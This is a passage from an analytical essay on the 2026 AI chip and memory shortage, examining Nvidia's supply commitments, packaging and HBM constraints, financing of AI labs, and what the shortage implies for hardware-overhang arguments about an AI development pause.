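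The early results suggest that paying for capacity in advance increases supply slowly. Between August and November, Nvidia's commitments rose by $111 billion, while its expected revenue for fiscal 2028 rose by about $42 billion, from $699 billion to $741 billion. Making the extra products would cost only about $12 billion, so most of the new commitments must cover later years or more expensive memory.

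### Decisions made two years earlier

If capacity takes two years to build, the shortage of 2026 began when buyers and suppliers declined to pay for more capacity in 2024. Memory is the clearest case. SK Hynix's M15X plant and Micron's packaging plant in Singapore were both under discussion in 2024, but were due to add supply only in late 2026 and 2027. HBM sales in 2024 were about $18 billion. To build enough for 2026, a memory maker would have had to bet on several more years of very fast growth, and would have owned idle factories if it was wrong.

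In 2023, analysts saw little reason for the packaging companies Amkor and ASE to risk expanding. In 2026, Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL were adding capacity with Nvidia's backing. This change fits the view that the companies had lacked a customer willing to carry the risk, though the technology had also matured, so Nvidia's commitments may not have been the only cause.

AI developers also appear to have bought too little. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power at xAI's data centers, apparently because it had not reserved enough in advance. Huang similarly wished Nvidia had invested "more and sooner" in AI laboratories. Neither company could have known in 2024 that demand would grow so much. A developer that had reserved three times as much and then lost its customers might have gone bankrupt.

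On this view, only the budgets of two years earlier caused the shortage. More money in 2026 could change who received the existing chips and pay for production lines that would open in 2028.

Telling suppliers' caution apart from physical limits requires evidence of what happens once somebody removes the financial risk. Money cannot easily shorten the time between a firm, funded order and the extra output. For Kinsus, that time is about 8 to 13 months until production starts and almost two years until the expansion is complete. Any earlier delay, while suppliers waited for a customer to commit, would reflect caution.

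Toolmakers' order books would also help. If toolmakers had unsold machines while chipmakers complained of shortages, the chipmakers were choosing not to expand. In October 2024, makers of packaging tools had little left to sell for the following year. Comparing suppliers would provide better evidence. If those with guaranteed customers expanded much faster than similar suppliers without them, the others had been limiting their expansion out of caution.

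Nvidia's use of its own cash is harder to interpret. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, and its board had just authorized another $150 billion of share repurchases. If Nvidia expected to miss $100 billion of sales, it could have offered some of that money to suppliers. Perhaps suppliers could not have used it quickly enough, or Nvidia thought it had already taken on enough risk.

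### Longer lead times at larger scale

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Small projects can rent existing chips, but very large ones need new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
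| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds four to five years to the lead time, so the estimate of a year per step fits the table. That estimate is rough, and near the end of the same essay Epoch AI treats eight months per step as its main estimate and four months as plausible. xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, which shows that determined companies can sometimes move much faster.

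A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. If every order takes two years to fill and orders double annually, deliveries also double annually. Growth slows only if lead times keep lengthening or if investors wait for the results of one project before paying for the next.

For the first case, let *g* be the factor by which orders grow each year and *a* the extra years of lead time for each tenfold increase. The number of years in which computing power grows tenfold is then:

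*T* = 1/log₁₀(*g*) + *a*

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year, at which rate it would grow tenfold in 2.9 years. An extra year of lead time would extend that to 3.9 years, slowing annual growth to 1.8-fold. Four extra months would slow it to about 2.0-fold.

OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and at 1.8-fold, around 2032. Epoch AI's adjusted date is about 2035, which implies growth of only 1.5-fold a year. Its date is probably later because the essay assumes that investors will scale up in stages and check the returns each time.

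Events in 2026 do not fit that assumption well. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing that year and signed up for data centers that would not open until 2028. Companies can avoid much of the slowdown by ordering before they know the returns, but they then need somebody to bear a larger loss if the returns disappoint.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Output could grow quickly in 2023 because TSMC had idle wafer lines and a stock of finished dies waiting to be packaged. Later growth required new production lines at almost every step, so a supply limit would produce a slowdown like this one.

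But budgets can account for the growth equally well. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies had been growing by about 70 percent a year, and by one estimate each dollar bought 39 percent more computing power every year. Together, those rates imply that the computing power bought grew about 2.4-fold a year. The match is weak evidence of whether supply or budgets set the pace, because chip sales and spending on chips measure the same purchases.

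### Whether money began to run short

Shares in AI companies dropped sharply in the fall of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that the main American index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the worst day, November 5, to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

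Nvidia's shares fell further, losing more than 36 percent in the month to November 17 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That month included Huang's resignation over personal conduct, announced on November 12, which had nothing to do with chip demand, so the larger fall is poor evidence about AI budgets.

After its share price falls 25 percent, a company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are less exposed to such a fall because they pay for most of their chips from cash flow and borrowing. Nvidia expected capital spending by the top five to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. If 60 percent of the increase went to servers, as at Alphabet, that would be $300 billion. Hyperscalers bought 55 percent of Nvidia's data-center products in the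 July quarter. At that share, they would spend about $230 billion more if Nvidia's sales doubled. Their expected budgets would cover this, though some of the remainder would go to their own chips.

The AI laboratories were in a weaker position. Kress said in August that they were growing "faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", but also that a lack of computing power was limiting their growth. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and had arranged for six investment firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to set up financing intended to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. It had also begun to guarantee small cloud companies a minimum income from part of a data center, in return for a share of the rent above that minimum.

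Nvidia's largest guarantee was for a data center campus in Ohio. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, reports that Nvidia would provide up to $105 billion in guarantees to help OpenAI secure a lease there and would be the only chip supplier. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that the guarantee covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI left and the buildings were worth less than the agreed amount, Nvidia would have to make up the difference, up to the limit.

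*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the company had earlier considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in November at $540 billion, about $150 billion more than its commitments to suppliers alone.

This support may have determined whether Nvidia had a shortage at all. Kress expected the laboratories that relied on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business the next year. A quarter of the $741 billion that Nvidia expected to supply is about $185 billion, which is more than the gap of about $106 billion between demand and supply. If those laboratories could have bought nothing without Nvidia's help, demand would have fallen to about $662 billion, below the expected supply. If they could have paid for more than about 43 percent of their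 purchases on their own, there would still have been a shortage. Kress said that one of them had secured substantial capacity without Nvidia's credit, so the true effect was probably somewhere in between.

Payment terms are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, Tunguz (2026) reports that the average time customers took to pay Nvidia rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. The amount they owed grew by 64 percent while revenue grew by 18 percent. Tunguz, an investor, sees this as a sign that Nvidia is lending to buyers who cannot pay for their own growth. Kress attributed the slower payment to large orders from customers with good credit ratings. In that case it would be a concession to strong buyers, which a seller with a long queue would not normally need to make.

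None of this had reduced Nvidia's sales by November. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter after most of the fall in share prices, but customers had probably placed many of those orders months earlier. The Ohio guarantee concerns a later period, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts, out of about 8 gigawatts, should be ready by 2028. By then, the substrate and packaging lines that Nvidia is paying for should be adding to supply. If its customers cannot raise money that year, Nvidia will owe suppliers for parts it cannot use.

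## What the shortages say about a hardware overhang

People who warn of a hardware overhang have different reserves of computing power in mind. AI developers might have money to spend on chips at once, or they might take over chips that others are using. Chipmakers might switch factories from phone and PC chips to accelerators. Chips might also pile up and improve during a pause in frontier training, and developers could use them when the pause ends. The shortages limit each reserve differently.

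### Money that could buy chips now

Chip factories are cheap compared with what companies pay for accelerators. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Dean (2025) calculate that Nvidia's 2025 earnings, about $100 billion, could cover three years of TSMC's entire capital spending, which had been about $30 billion a year over the previous five years. If Nvidia used a fifth of TSMC's capacity, about $6 billion a year of factory spending supported some $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. Patel and Dean call this a "fab capex overhang" (a fab is a chip factory) and warn against underestimating how much supply can grow when buyers pay more.

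The $6 billion leaves out memory factories and everything else in a server, so the true ratio is less extreme. It is still good evidence that the industry could afford more factories, but not that they could open soon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported that TSMC had run short of clean-room space and would be unable to fully meet demand for its 3 nm wafers for the next two years. TSMC had raised its capital spending sharply in 2021 and then kept it roughly flat, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

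In the meantime, developers together can add no more chips than the factories make. Epoch AI's estimates imply that chip companies sold about 4 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates totaling about 6.1 million for the five best-supplied developers, or 38 percent of the 16 million then in operation. If the five had bought the same share of the 4 million new chips, they would have added 1.5 million and reached about 7.7 million.

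If the five developers had instead had unlimited money and bought every chip sold that quarter, they would have reached about 10.1 million, a third more, but the world's total would have been the same. Higher prices might have raised production a little. Nvidia's revenue beat its own forecast by 7 percent in the October 2026 quarter, and 7 percent more chips would have added less than 4 percent to the five developers' computing power.

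A single developer could have gained far more. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so buying the whole quarter's output would have more than tripled its computing power. During a shortage, one company with unspent money can therefore suddenly gain a lot of computing power, but the leading developers as a group can gain only a modest amount.

### Chips that other users are running

Taking over installed chips avoids the wait for factories. It also has a simple upper limit:

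maximum growth = 1 / *s*

Here *s* is the share of the world's computing power that the developer already has. A lab with 10 percent could increase its computing power at most tenfold, and only by taking every other chip in the world. A group of labs with half the total could at most double theirs.

| Who takes over all the other chips | Share at the end of 2025 | Maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 7% | 13-fold |
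| OpenAI alone | 11% | 9-fold |
| All five developers | 38% | 2.6-fold |
| All five, if only 12 million H100 equivalents were running | 51% | 2-fold |

The shares are uncertain. The five developers as a group could grow 3.8-fold if every estimate for them were at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but only 1.8-fold if every estimate were at the high end.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a ninefold increase takes about 19 months and a 2.6-fold increase about eight. So even if the five developers took every other AI chip in the world, they would get only about eight months ahead of a fast but ordinary schedule.

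Few of those chips were idle by 2026. Chiam and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis asked every specialized GPU cloud it knew for a small cluster and found them all sold out. In 2024, by contrast, start-ups had been renting out clusters they no longer needed.

A company can still take over existing chips quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic then rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal would give Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, whereas making an H100 takes about half a year.

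Colossus 1 added about a quarter to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. According to a filing by xAI's parent company, SpaceX, quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the chips almost as fast as it got them.

Colossus 1 may have been unusually easy to take over because its owner had a second, newer site for its own models. Other users will not always give up their chips so readily. GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

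Google and Meta could reassign chips without renting any. Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. If Google had given DeepMind the rest, the lab would have had 2.5 times as much computing power. That would have been very expensive for Google, but it could have made the decision alone. Few companies can make decisions of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

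Developers can also shift chips they already have to a large training run. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training and half for serving users, so it could have doubled its research computing by closing its products. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. Even during a shortage, a lab willing to give up those other uses could therefore have made one training run several times larger without new chips, provided that its chips were close enough together to work on one model.

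AI developers have less and less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together begin with 20 percent of that computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They have 40 percent after about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent after five. From then on, they can grow little faster than chip production does.

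### Better software on busy chips

The shortages are almost no evidence against an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, where the chips already exist when somebody works out the software. Once the developer stops the old program, a better algorithm runs as well on a chip that was busy as on one that was idle. Busy chips may even be more useful, since they already have power, cooling and network connections.

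Steve Newman writes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) that the major American labs have been cutting the cost of a given level of AI capability tenfold a year. If OpenAI could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, it would gain slightly more than it would by taking over every other AI chip in the world.

Newman's tenfold figure measures how quickly existing abilities get cheaper. The most capable models have meanwhile become more expensive to use, so the figure doesn't measure how fast the frontier advances. It does show why AI abilities could jump suddenly even when Nvidia has a full order book. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and at least three labs had that much computing power at the end of 2025.

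### Factories that made phone and PC chips

Newman's main argument, published in May 2026, is that the AI boom could grow so quickly because AI companies were using up potential that had built up beforehand. Before ChatGPT, the chip industry was already huge and made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Factories can switch from one chip design to another fairly easily, so they could move capacity to AI. The world also had vast amounts of digital text for training and a great deal of office work that people already did on computers. In Newman's account, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

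Newman thinks the reserve of factory capacity is now running out. AI agents, which may work for hours on one request, have pushed demand above supply, and rental prices for old H100s have risen. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers, from which HBM is also made) in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. Once AI takes most of the output, little is left to divert from phones and PCs. Newman thinks this shortage may slow AI progress but will not stop it, because new factories are under construction and algorithms keep improving.

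The thousandfold figure is uncertain. It implies that capacity doubled about every five months, but the same essay gives a doubling time of seven months, which would mean growth of about 170-fold. Growth was faster in 2023 than later, which explains some of the difference. The starting count may also be too low if it leaves out older chips.

The limit on takeovers applies to factory output as well as to installed chips, so it can be used to test the rest of the argument. The table applies the limit to Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest AI chip designers.

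| Component in 2025 | The four designers' share | Maximum growth from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | about 12% | 8-fold |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 1.1-fold |
| HBM | over 90% | 1.1-fold |

An accelerator needs wafers, packaging and memory, so the smallest of the three figures applies. Newman is right that a large reserve existed, but it consisted of wafers. The factories that made 100 million gaming GPUs a year could add little packaging or memory capacity, because those chips use neither CoWoS nor HBM. The packaging shortage therefore began in 2023, while the wafer overhang still existed, although Newman's title suggests that one followed the other.

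The table understates the possible supply of memory, at least over a longer period, because memory makers can convert lines from ordinary DRAM, which phones and PCs use, to HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments in 2026 would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of that year's HBM demand, counted in bits. But a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and almost four times as much with the newest generation, so the freed lines could meet only about 20 to 27 percent of the year's HBM demand. If shipments fell by 10 percent, the low end of what they expect, the freed lines could meet 8 to 11 percent.

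Memory makers also had little reason to convert more lines to HBM, because ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it earned about as much or more. Chip designers would have had to offer more for HBM to change that, and Chiam and colleagues expected this to matter mainly in price negotiations for 2027.

The reserve of logic wafers shrank quickly in 2026, when the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would use just under 60 percent of 3 nm output that year and 86 percent in 2027. If AI took all the rest, its supply of 3 nm wafers would grow about 1.7-fold in 2026 and less than 1.2-fold in 2027. Phone makers could free some 3 nm wafers by moving to the newer 2 nm process, but AI chip designers planned to use that process too.

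A partial switch would yield less. In the same forecast, smartphones use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them, about 109,000 wafers, to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging. Smartphones and ordinary processors together took the roughly 40 percent of wafers that AI did not use, so AI was already getting at least 600,000 or so. The switch would therefore raise AI's wafer supply by less than a fifth.

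These forecasts come from a firm that sells its estimates to investors, and a deeper fall in phone sales would free more capacity. But they are consistent with Newman's claim that little of this reserve was left by 2026. A developer that made a breakthrough in 2023 could expect wafers as soon as TSMC could package them, while one that made a breakthrough in 2027 would also have to wait for new wafer capacity.

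### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Some opponents of a pause in AI development fear that chips would keep improving while training stopped. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" once the pause ended.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says that the longer a pause lasts, the larger this jump is likely to be. Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2023 for OpenAI to move fast. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI risk, points out that he then rushed to build far more hardware. This is a reason to doubt that the argument guided him, but the argument could still be right.

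*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023 and published later, calls that year's chip shortage "very strong evidence" that a pause would not create an overhang large enough to remove nearly all the obstacles to superhuman AI. It argues that a pause would weaken everything that drives AI progress. Companies would spend less on chip research, factories, algorithms and data centers, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers could not make up the lost time in a few months, because many of these steps have to happen one after another.

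A commenter named Logan drew the opposite conclusion. If chips are what holds AI back, then three years of better chips should produce a spike when training resumes. He assumed three new generations of Nvidia chips, each giving four times as much computing per dollar, or 64 times in all. Algorithms would improve at least as much, and developers would be willing to spend twice as much each year:

64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,800

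The first number is far too high. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, or 2.2 times in three years. Replacing the first 64 with 2.2 reduces the total to about 1,100. Most of that comes from algorithms, and a chip shortage provides little evidence about them.

The author replied that the shortage had occurred during a boom, which suggested that chipmakers were cautious about expanding. They would surely be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. Logan answered that physical limits constrain how fast anyone can build factories, and that Nvidia also sells to gamers and to companies running existing models. He also blamed part of the shortage on Nvidia's monopoly, but that explanation fits poorly with the company's queue of unfilled orders.

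The two sides disagree about whether investment in chips would continue without demand from frontier training. If it would, then even if a pause began during a shortage, the supply of chips, the scarcest input, would grow during the pause. If not, the shortage would continue. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, about 13 million of them that year. To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose a three-year pause had begun then and no chips wore out.

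| Yearly chip output during the pause | H100 equivalents after three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, as since 2024 | about 340 million | 17-fold |
| Stays at the 2025 level | about 59 million | 3-fold |
| Halves every year | about 31 million | 1.6-fold |

The answer depends partly on what the pause covers. Another commenter thought that a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem, because companies would keep buying chips to run existing models.

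Later evidence supports this view for a narrow pause. Research and training at the five large developers used about a fifth of the world's total computing power at the end of 2025, if the other four divided theirs as OpenAI did. Much of the demand that caused the 2026 shortage came from customers using AI. When there is a queue, lost orders also shorten it before they idle a factory. Based on forecasts from November 2026, demand for Nvidia's products in its next fiscal year could fall by an eighth before Nvidia sold less, if customers had not inflated their forecasts.

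The post's argument is stronger on expansion beyond the first year or two. Companies build factories for the demand they expect, and some of that demand depends on models that nobody has trained yet. Chipmakers remember the glut of 2022. A pause that stopped AI companies from improving their products might also frighten the investors who pay for data centers.

Unused chips would be more likely to pile up after a pause in 2026 than after one in 2023, because Nvidia has contracted to buy much more from its suppliers. Its commitments to them were about 24 times as large in November 2026 as in January 2024, so parts would keep arriving for some time even if its customers stopped buying. A small pile-up of this kind occurred in 2025, when export rules left Nvidia with H20 chips it could not sell.

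If customers kept buying chips during a pause, those chips would be in use when it ended. Frontier developers would then have to take them over from other users, at the cost and within the limits described above. Only chips in storage would be available without displacing other users, and no company would keep making chips for long if they were only going into storage.

### Overhangs in other technologies

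AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example of a technology whose progress stopped for outside reasons while an important input kept improving, and then caught up. It draws on 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, which together include several hundred graphs.

The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Records then rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed.

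Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause and a full recovery. But the cause of the pause was internal, since the next generation needed three technical changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that producers had suddenly become much more efficient, although the study found no usable figures on their costs.

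One explanation in the study is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. Investors and skilled workers may also have left by the time a ban ends.

Very few of the study's several hundred graphs include a pause imposed from outside, and even fewer include one that ended completely. The study therefore shows that overhangs are rare, largely because such pauses are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about what would follow one.

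A reader commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, the LessWrong copy of the study, proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted warships between the world wars, as an example. They calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. The study's author looked into the case and found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. A naval specialist added that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty. The war raised spending so much that little can be learned from the case about the effect of the pause.

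A stronger objection, from a comment on the AI Impacts blog, is that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. This again assumes that chip investment would continue. In the case of the land speed record, investment in jet engines continued because air forces and airlines paid for the improvements and racing cars were a negligible part of the market. AI chips don't have comparable buyers outside AI. Gamers and phone makers would keep paying for better logic wafers, but HBM and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely to AI, so a ban on all AI work would remove nearly all the customers for both.
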